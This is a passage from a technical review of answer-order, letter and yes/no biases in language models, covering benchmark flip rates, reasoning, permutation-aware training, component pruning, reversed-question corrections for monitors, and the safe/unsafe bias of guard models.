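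About 16% of questions stopped flipping under the reversal product, and roughly two in five of these settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these wrong answers, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across all the orders. In about two in five, the model had switched between wrong options without the reversal product and was never right in any rotation. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from bad evidence, which reordering can't fix.

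A developer who treats agreement between orders as a sign of correctness would trust these answers too much. For example, a majority vote over a fixed set of orders always returns the same text, so its flip rate is zero regardless of its accuracy. Hanna and Feng tested another method that can't flip, in which the model answers without seeing the options and a program picks the option with the most similar text. GPT-4.1 mini got 46.7% of MMLU questions right this way, compared with 81.8% when it chose a letter.

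A model that answers more consistently than others can still be less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on clinical questions with varied prompts. Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers and had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5%. Ok and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and found that stable models were usually more accurate, but that correlation doesn't mean any particular stable answer is likely to be right.

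### Reordering or repetition

Testing only the four rotations of a four-option question understates how often its answer can change. Eight of the checkpoints also answered these questions in all 24 orders, and their average flip rate was 47.2%, compared with 37.7% for the rotations alone. Rotations are still adequate for comparing models, because the combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost identically on both rates.

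The opposite error is possible with closed models, because they can answer the same prompt differently when asked twice. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, then repeated the original order.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | Different answer, same order (%) | Different answer, new order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
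| gpt-6-luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

The last two columns each compare two answers at a time, while the flip rate compares four. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. A conservative test found no significant letter preference in any of the three. So their flip rates can't be read as measures of sensitivity to order.

Random variation doesn't explain the flips of at least one closed model, GPT-4.1 mini. Hanna and Feng asked it 100 of their MMLU questions four times in the same order and got identical answers on all 100, although its flip rate on the full set was 20.3%.

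Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (*Same Evidence, Different Answer*, 2026) tested newer models on text and image questions, with the answer options in six different orders. ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer at least once on 9% of the questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%. They also repeated identical prompts for two Gemini models, and reordering caused substantially more changes than repetition did. They didn't run this check on ChatGPT or Claude, so an unknown share of those models' changes may be random.

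## Larger models, reasoning and training against the bias

Models have become far more accurate since the first tests of letter bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models to find out whether the bias has shrunk too. They moved each MMLU question's correct answer to A, then to B, C and D, and measured accuracy at each letter.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst letter. The reasoning prompt adds "Let's think step by step", and all the models ran without their separate thinking modes. The last column gives the widest gap among the Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish translations of the questions, with the reasoning prompt.

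| Model | No examples | Five examples | Reasoning prompt | Five reasoned examples | Widest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
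| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Model size poorly predicts the gap on plain questions (first column), although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. The smallest model does have the widest gap, but Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is less than half its size.

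Adding five worked examples to the prompt widened the gap for three models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. This resembles GPT-3's tendency to repeat labels from its prompt. The paper suggests the answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread over the letters, but its conclusion refers to examples with evenly spread letters, so the cause is unclear.

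The reasoning prompt narrowed the gap for six of the eight models. It left GPT-5.2's gap unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4 points. Li and colleagues say the bias is consistently low with five reasoned examples, but GPT-5.2's gap of 8.1 points doesn't fit that description.

A model with a small gap in English can also have a large one in another language. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in the other three languages, while Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic and less than 4 in the others. Chance can't explain gaps of this size. Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions per language, and if moving the correct answer changed whether a model was right on a random tenth of them, the gap would average only about one point. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model with a small gap in every language.

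The paper's strongest claim is that models with a thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, are almost immune to position bias. Li and colleagues tested this only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking narrowed V3.2's gap. V4's gap was already small with the reasoning prompt, so thinking could hardly narrow it, and V4's accuracy fell. The claim therefore depends mainly on V3.2. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, although its results with reasoning prompts give the most reason to doubt the claim.

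### Reasoning models on shuffled law questions

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested more reasoning models. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, and its questions have five options. Ku gave eight models 1,037 questions from ten past tests with the options in their original order, then again with the options in one fixed random order. In a separate experiment, each model answered every question five times without reordering.

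| Model | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Questions that changed between right and wrong (%) | Five identical answers to the same prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 0.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 1.1 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 94.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 3.1 | 92.8 |
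| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 6.2 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 35.3 |

Ku also used 77 questions from a test released after the training cutoffs of all the models. Shuffling changed the scores of the six larger models by at most two questions.

Ku concludes that none of the models has a position bias. The nearly constant accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a letter preference hardly changes total accuracy when the correct answers are spread over all the letters. For example, the two small models' accuracy hardly moved even though a quarter or more of their answers changed between right and wrong. Much of that change is probably random, because these models often gave different answers to the same prompt.

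A better check is how often each letter appears among the answers, and Ku found no significant departure from equal shares. But GPT-5 made only about a dozen errors, so even a strong preference for one letter could barely have changed its counts. The results show that option order hardly matters on questions that are easy for a strong model, but not whether it matters on harder ones.

Ku also switched off thinking in two models. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% for GPT-5 and from 97.9% to 95.4% for Claude Opus 4. Ku did not compare shuffled and original orders with thinking off, so the study can't show whether reasoning had reduced a bias.

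No one appears to have published a test of the strongest models available in December 2026 that puts the correct answer at each letter with reasoning on and off. The nearest evidence is the small test of closed models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, in which gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer about as often when the options stayed in place as when they moved. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct option through all four positions for three models, including a Claude Sonnet, but it hid the questions in order to find ones that could be answered from the options alone.

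### How reasoning can outweigh a preference

In the log-odds model from the first section, reasoning can help without changing the prior. Suppose a language model prefers A to B by 1.0 in log-odds, and before reasoning the evidence favours B by 0.5. The model answers "A". If reasoning raises the evidence for B to 4.0, the model favours B by 3.0 and answers "B". The preference for A is still 1.0, but it now changes the answer only on questions where the evidence for B stays below 1.0 after reasoning.

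Li and colleagues provide some support for this account from another task, in which one of 20 documents contains the answer. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. For about two-thirds, they attributed the improvement to the model comparing conflicting documents or picking out the relevant one, both of which produce better evidence. They found no clear reason for the rest.

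The same account predicts that more reasoning will help little on close calls, because if two options are about equally good, it will reveal little difference between them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it, but this affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

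In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) varied the number of options from 5 to 160. As the list grew, the correct answer's score fell towards that of its strongest competitor, and the models increasingly chose options near the start. The models still favoured early options when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the pattern.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in these tests but did little to reduce either problem. Two other methods worked better for Llama-3.1-8B with 160 options. One splits the list into small groups and compares the winners, and the other combines answers from several random orderings of the options. On two datasets, each method raised accuracy by roughly 20 points over a single pass.

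Reasoning could also fail to correct a letter preference that acts before the reasoning starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of reasoning models to predict whether they would call an external tool. It could sometimes do so with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the decision the other way, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The models then often justified the new decision in their written reasoning. A letter preference that acted this early could shape the whole rationale.

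But a decision that a classifier can predict early isn't necessarily final. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give if stopped partway through a calculation. That answer changed substantially and usually settled on the correct one only near the end. Neither study tested answer letters, so it remains unclear how often a written rationale merely follows an early preference for a letter.

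Reasoning helps in a different way when a model writes the questions, because the model can plan where to put the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Gemini 3 Pro put the correct answer at B and C too often. Telling models to balance the positions almost removed the imbalance when Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote questions about news articles, but smaller models still struggled. A model answering someone else's questions can't apply such an instruction without knowing the answers.

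### Rewarding the same choice in every order

A developer can also train a model to ignore the order of the options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, gives each a reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

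Standard GRPO compares each sampled answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model always answers "A" and is rewarded only for being right. Its answers to a given prompt are then all right or all wrong, depending on whether the correct option is listed at A, so they all get the same reward. Since no answer scores above the average for its prompt, the model learns nothing.

The permutation-aware version pools the answers from several orders of one question. With four options, it uses the four rotations and the reversed order. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages an answer, is

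advantage = (reward − mean reward over all orders) / standard deviation over all orders

Now the correct "A" is above average and the incorrect ones are below it, so training favours following the text.

The reward has a second part for agreement:

reward = correctness + λ × agreement

Correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Agreement is +1 if the answer picks the text that was most common across all the orders, and −1 if it picks another text or there is a tie. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 and add small terms for length and format. Leaving those aside, the possible rewards without a tie are:

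| Answer | Correct text is most common | A wrong text is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | +2 | 0 |
| Most common wrong text | −2 | 0 |
| Any other wrong text | −2 | −2 |

As the right-hand column shows, a model that usually picks one wrong text gets no more reward for its occasional correct answers than for its usual mistake. With λ at 2, the mistake would get +1 and the correct answer −1, so training would make the model consistently wrong. In the experiments, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

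The main results compare the original models answering directly with trained models that reason first, so they mix the effects of training and reasoning. Another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separates the two. In the table, consistency is the average share of the 24 possible orders in which the model chose its most common answer. GPQA contains very hard science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small selection from MMLU.

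| Model and answer format | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA consistency (%) | TinyMMLU accuracy (%) | TinyMMLU consistency (%) | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct | 27.3 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| Original, reasoned | 24.5 | 53.9 | 62.4 | 74.3 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| Trained, direct | 31.0 | 54.1 | 66.5 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| Trained, reasoned | 32.1 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 81.9 | 89.3 | 92.9 |

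Training made the model's answers more consistent even when it answered directly, without reasoning first. On GPQA, reasoning alone raised the original model's consistency by 14 points, but its accuracy fell to about chance.

Much of the improvement comes from ordinary training on correct answers. Standard GRPO already brought this model's consistency to 55.6% on GPQA, 77.9% on TinyMMLU and 92.1% on ARC. The permutation-aware version added another 0.8 to 4.0 points. It added up to 9.2 points for Qwen3-8B but less than 1 for Qwen3-32B. It also helped when the models chose between two responses. On MT-Bench, a set of such comparisons, Llama made the same choice in both orders 88.0% of the time after permutation-aware training, compared with 80.6% after standard GRPO.

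Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then tested what bias remained in the trained Llama by changing only the letters or only the positions of the options. Changing the positions reduced consistency more on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC, consistency was 91.9% when the positions changed and 95.6% when the letters changed. The remaining bias in this model seems to depend more on position than on the letters.

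Supervised fine-tuning can also target consistency, but its results vary more. The same study tested an earlier method, PIF, which uses deliberately wrong examples to teach a model which text belongs to each letter. PIF raised Qwen3-8B's consistency on GPQA from 48.2% to 68.7% but left Llama's on TinyMMLU at about 69%. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) applies a related idea to long prompts. Its method collects a model's reasoning when the relevant documents are in favourable places, then trains the model to reproduce that reasoning when they are elsewhere.

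Like PriDe, training of this kind suits lettered lists and pairs of responses but not fixed answers such as "yes" and "no".

### Editing the components that carry the preference

Some researchers have tried to find the bias inside the model and remove it. A language model builds each prediction by adding up the outputs of many components. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, while feed-forward layers add weighted combinations of fixed vectors. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiplied each component's output by the matrix that produces the token scores, which gives the component's direct contribution to each label's score.

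In Llama-2 7B, they traced several biases to different components:

- **Label words.** With no input at all, the feed-forward vectors most relevant to the labels favoured "positive" over "negative", and "good" over "bad" by a larger margin. The model's verdicts on film reviews leaned the same way.
- **Recent examples.** One attention head gave more weight to the last example in the prompt, whatever its label. Another head in the same layer tended to attend to the example whose label matched the review, and this pattern alone classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.
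- **Option A.** Feed-forward vectors favoured the letter A, and an attention head favoured whichever option came first.

The last finding suggests that the two kinds of selection bias may arise in different parts of the model, with the letter preference in the feed-forward layers and the place preference in attention. But it comes from one older model, so it is weak evidence of how common this arrangement is.

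UniBias removes model components that affect the labels, favour some labels over others, and contribute almost the same amount for every item. It uses 20 labelled items per class to choose the cutoffs that give the most balanced average scores. Across 12 datasets, with one example per class in the prompt, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-2 7B from 67.1% to 70.5%, compared with 68.7% for domain-context calibration. On the multiple-choice questions in ARC, it raised accuracy only from 51.9% to 53.1%, the same as contextual calibration.

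The small advantage over calibration makes sense because a component that contributes nearly the same amount for every item is close to a constant prior, and removing it does much the same as subtracting that prior from the output. Removing a component can have wider effects, though, because later components take what it adds as input.

Those effects can be harmful. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues applied UniBias to newer models, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TinyMMLU from 54.2% to 61.1%. But on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6% and its consistency from 73.8% to 45.9%. The removed components were probably also useful.

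In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same questions with the answer options in different orders and compared its internal states when it was right and when it was wrong. The average difference was largest in the final layers, which they took to be the main location of the bias. This is weak evidence, because internal states tend to grow larger in later layers regardless of bias, and the average may also reflect other differences between right and wrong answers.

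Other evidence suggests that position information is more widely spread. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that a classifier could partly predict where a model would put the correct answer, using the model's internal states before it wrote the options. The signal was present across many layers. Altering a middle layer of Llama-3.2-3B moved more than 22% of the answers from A to B.

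Choi and colleagues' remedy zeroes the rows of the output matrix that interact most with the average difference, about 0.002% of the model's weights. On ARC, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 52.3% to 56.7% and that of Bloomz, an older model, from 43.9% to 46.8%. Mistral-7B did not improve. Adding an "I don't know" option and ignoring it when reading out the answer helped Llama-3 more, raising its accuracy to 60.7%. Combining the two remedies raised it to 65.3%.

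These gains partly reflect the first-token readout. When Choi and colleagues instead matched Llama-3's written response to the most similar option, the model scored 65.7% on ARC without any remedy, and its accuracy was more even across the letters than with both remedies. For Llama-3, reading the answer this way worked at least as well as editing the model, but the written response was worse for the other two models.

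## Yes and no as answers

Many monitors and graders prompt a language model with a question and use its "Yes" or "No" as the verdict. A bias towards one of these words causes different errors depending on the question. A model biased towards "No" will miss unsafe messages when the question is "Is this message unsafe?" and raise false alarms when it is "Is this message safe?"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measured this preference in 29 models. The researchers generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates, using inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Some inferences are valid, such as concluding that Savir might be at a party because he will probably be there. Others are invalid, such as concluding that two people will probably both attend because each of them probably will. Each inference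 appeared in affirmative questions, such as "Is it true that...?", and in negated ones, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverse the correct answer. The researchers took the verdict from the first token of each answer.

### The competence floor

Because every inference appears in both forms, a model that always answers "Yes" is right half the time. To expose such models, Hasan and colleagues compute accuracy separately for questions where "Yes" is correct and questions where "No" is correct:

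Acc(Yes) = ½ (accuracy on valid inferences, affirmative + accuracy on invalid inferences, negated)

Acc(No) = ½ (accuracy on valid inferences, negated + accuracy on invalid inferences, affirmative)

The competence floor is the lower of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No), the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and on those whose correct answer is no. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect reasoner. The difference, Acc(Yes) − Acc(No), is positive when the model leans towards yes and negative when it leans towards no.

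Qwen3-0.6B was right on 93.8% of the questions where "Yes" was correct but only 9.5% of those where "No" was, so its floor was 0.095. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing. The table shows some of the other models.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy where "Yes" is correct (%) | Accuracy where "No" is correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82 | 67 | 87 |
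| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 57 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 74 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 72 | 53 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62 | 52 | 53 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 61 | 29 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56 | 95 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 49 | 47 |

Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.67. Fifteen leaned towards "Yes" and 14 towards "No". The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, where the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned towards "Yes" and those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned towards "No".

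A low floor can come from weak evidence as well as from a fixed answer, because the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the gap between them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had almost no lean but was near chance on both kinds of question.

Negation can also lower the floor. Opus 4.7 showed almost no lean on affirmative questions, accepting 89% of valid inferences and rejecting 87% of invalid ones. On negated questions, it was right 76% of the time when the answer was "No" and 25% when it was "Yes". Hasan and colleagues argue that negation is not the main source of the bias, because computing the floor from affirmative questions alone ranks the models similarly and puts ten of them above chance. Their argument holds for the most biased models, but Opus's apparent lean towards "No" comes almost entirely from the negated questions.

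The results provide little evidence about reasoning, because Hasan and colleagues turned it off in DeepSeek-R1 and set it to the lowest level in gpt-oss. All three DeepSeek-R1 models leaned towards "Yes" and had floors below 0.22, while both gpt-oss models leaned towards "No" and had floors above 0.5.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning. It asked models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale from −1 (always "no" to both questions) to +1 (always "yes" to both), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, and reasoning moved it 0.70 closer to zero. But GPT-5.4-mini went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 with a little and +0.11 with a lot, so reasoning doesn't always reduce the bias.

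### Agreement in surveys and in models

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, which researchers call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for the same tendency. Braun worded 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish in five ways each, which gave 37,975 variations. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four were yes/no questions, including "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

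The table compares how many times the model answered "No" to the plain yes/no question with how many times it chose the matching option in the neutral version.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +190% | +132% | −29% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +203% | +220% | +27% |
| Gemma-2-27B | +144% | +12% | +536% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +31% | −3% | +81% |
| GPT-4o | +70% | −24% | +21% |

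Braun concluded that in English the models favour the word "No" itself, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. On this reading, the bias is neither acquiescence nor a tendency to disagree. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The English result depends heavily on the neutral version, which always listed the option matching "Yes" first. That option was correct for about 49% of the English questions, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it 86% of the time. Some of the increase in "No" may therefore come from removing a preference for the first option or its label. On the plain question in English, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma answered "Yes" more often than "Yes" was correct (59% and 71%), while the other three models did so less often (37% to 38%).

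Bhatt and Ivanova provide better evidence of a lean towards "No", because their question sets had equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, such as "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" They found a moderate lean towards "No" across their 12 open-weight models before applying their correction. The last example in the prompt had the answer "Yes", so a tendency to repeat the latest label would have favoured "Yes". Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually leaned less. On bAbI, one of the two answers made up 91% of the verdicts of the base Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned version.

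### Reversing the question

A developer can measure a preference for "Yes" or "No" without labelled data by asking two opposite questions about the same item. Let e be the evidence that a message is unsafe, and let b now be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", both in log-odds. Then

log-odds of "Yes" to "Is it unsafe?" = b + e

log-odds of "Yes" to "Is it safe?" = b − e

Half the sum of the two is b, and half the difference is e.

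Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.27 when asked "Is it unsafe?" about a message, and 0.12 when asked "Is it safe?" It would answer "No" to both, which is contradictory. The log-odds of "Yes" are −1.0 and −2.0. Half their sum is −1.5, a strong preference for "No". Removing that preference leaves half their difference, +0.5, which corresponds to a 0.62 probability that the message is unsafe.

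This works like PriDe's reordering, except that the developer changes the question to give each answer the opposite meaning. If the model leans towards "safe" because unsafe messages are rare, that lean moves from one answer to the other when the question changes, so it counts as part of e and the correction keeps it. But the correction also keeps an unjustified lean towards "safe". The method doubles the number of calls, unless the developer estimates b on a sample and reuses it.

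When a model returns only text, the developer can count answers instead. The "Yes" rates for two opposite questions should add up to 100%. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) applied this test to eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages, using pairs such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "No", and the two "Yes" rates added up to only 78% on average.

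Braun's data give a different result. In English, "Yes" made up 60% to 65% of the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions combined for four of the five models, and 49% for GPT-4o. Its share was above half for all five models in Polish and ranged from 43% to 67% in German. Braun reports more "No" answers to the English "disagree" question for four of the models, but this compares them with how often the models had chosen the second neutral option. A "No" to that question means the first option, and all five models answered "No" less often than they had chosen the first option.

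Most models tested in these studies have some preference between the two words. On plain questions, recent instruction-tuned models seem to favour "No" more often than "Yes", but the size of the preference is much less predictable. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the average for each model ranged from −0.05 to −0.19, where −0.5 would mean always answering "No". More than half of the variation was specific to particular combinations of model and language. A developer therefore has to measure the preference for each model, language and wording.

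### When negation breaks the baseline

The reversed question gives the right value of b only if the two questions produce equal and opposite evidence. Hasan and colleagues' results show that this condition often fails when the reversal uses a negation. The table gives average accuracy across their 29 models for five ways of asking about the same inferences.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy (%) | Negated question | Accuracy (%) |
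|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that...? | 71.0 | Is it false that...? | 58.4 |
| Is it correct that...? | 69.9 | Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0 |
| Is it probable that...? | 71.4 | Is it not probable that...? | 56.5 |
| Is it valid to conclude that...? | 67.6 | Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8 |
| Does it follow that...? | 67.7 | Does it not follow that...? | 29.2 |

The researchers then compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", which have the same literal meaning. Average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. It fell from 77.6% to 13.7% for Gemma 4 12B, from 78.5% to 17.5% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Opus 4.7.

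A preference for "Yes" can't explain scores this low. Eleven of the 15 templates are valid inferences, so a model that always answered "Yes" to the negated questions would score about 27%. All three models scored lower, so they must have answered many of the questions the wrong way round. Gemma 4 12B said "Yes" 76% of the time, close to the share of inferences that are valid, as if the question had been "Is it correct that...?" The scores with "incorrect" and "invalid" are also less impressive than they look, since always answering "No" would have scored 73%.

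In English, "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement, so a "Yes" may mean "Yes, it is correct". Huang and colleagues tested for this by having models start a sentence with "yes" or "no", then comparing that word with the judgment in the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. "Yes" nearly always meant that the act was wrong when the question was "Don't you think it was wrong?", but usually meant that the model did not agree when the question was "Do you not agree?" Some of the errors in Hasan and colleagues' study may therefore be correct judgments with an unexpected "Yes", but they can't be identified from the first token alone.

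The baseline fails if a model answers a negated question as though the "not" were absent. Suppose the model has no preference between "Yes" and "No", and the evidence that a message is unsafe is worth +3 in log-odds. The log-odds of "Yes" are then +3 for "Is it unsafe?" They should be −3 for "Is it not unsafe?", but they are +3 again if the model ignores the "not". Half the sum, which is meant to measure the preference for "Yes", is +3, and half the difference, which is meant to measure the evidence, is zero. The correction would therefore turn a clear, correct verdict into an even split. In Huang and colleagues' tests, switching to negative questions reversed the direction of the measured preference in 19 of the 48 combinations.

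Opposite questions can also get inconsistent answers when neither contains a negation. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked five models to judge news headlines as simulated survey respondents. The models judged 24.6% of the headlines positive when the answer options were the neutral letters K and L. The share was 23.2% when the question was "Is this headline positive?", but 59.3% when it was "Is this headline negative?" and "No" counted as positive. Relative to the K and L result, a constant preference for "No" should have lowered the share on the first question and raised it on the second by similar amounts in log-odds. Almost all of the change came from the second question, so an average of the two preferences would be wrong for both questions.

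Sometimes a "No" to both questions is reasonable. A borderline message may be neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and a model can be neutral about a course of action.

### Wording a monitor's question

A monitor's question and its reversed version should both avoid "not". "Does this message comply with the policy?" is a better counterpart to "Does this message break the policy?" than "Does this message not break the policy?" The developer should still check that the two questions work as opposites. If the log-odds of "Yes" are 1 higher for one message than for another on the first question, they should be 1 lower on the reversed question. This check requires a varied set of messages but no labels. A few clear cases with known answers can confirm that "Yes" means what the developer thinks it means.

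The order of "yes" and "no" in the instruction also matters. Huang attributed −0.70 of Sonnet 4.5's −0.91 score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its place after "yes" in "Answer ONLY with yes or no". Alternating the order would cancel only the −0.21.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters can reveal a different preference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 with ordinary yes/no answers but favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 with letters. That preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang reversed the whole question instead of only swapping "approve" and "oppose".

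A letter can also stand for a full statement, such as "The message is unsafe". Huang and colleagues found that models given such options slightly favoured the second statement, and also the one that repeated the question's key word. Reversing the statements cancels only the preference for the second statement, so the researchers recommend varying both the order and the question.

They also recommend reading the whole sentence instead of its first word. Huang tested a version of this in which models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions. This method requires an extra model call, and the classifier needs an option for responses with no clear decision.

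## Guard models that answer safe or unsafe

Guard models are language models trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Developers can't reorder "safe" and "unsafe" as they would A and B, and a guard trained on one fixed question may handle the reversed question badly. Developers can still use a blank input to check for bias. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to do this with safety classifiers.

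Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets, using a first-token readout. Six of the models classify both prompts and responses: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, a "Defensive" and a "Permissive" version of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project, classify only responses.

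### One space as the whole prompt

The blank test replaced the prompt with a single space, and then with the word "unsafe". For response classification, it replaced both the prompt and the response with a space. The table gives the probability of "safe" as a percentage.

| Model | Prompt is a space | Prompt is "unsafe" | Prompt and response are spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 73.1 |
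| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 98.8 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 91.7 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 89.3 |

For the blank prompt, the log-odds of "safe" range from −0.9 for Aegis-Guard Defensive to 5.3 for WildGuard. Liu and colleagues stress how easily the one word "unsafe" changes the prediction, but it did so in only two of the six models, Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Permissive. The word lowered the log-odds of "safe" by 1.4 to 2.9 in all six, and only those two started close enough above zero for the verdict to change.

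### Whether a blank has a right answer

Unlike a blank film review, which is neither positive nor negative, a blank message arguably has a correct verdict of "safe", because it can't break a content policy. The test therefore can't show whether a probability of 98.9% comes from a preference for the word "safe", from training data in which most messages were safe, or from correctly classifying the message as harmless. Only Aegis-Guard Defensive gives an answer that is hard to defend, because it would flag an empty message.

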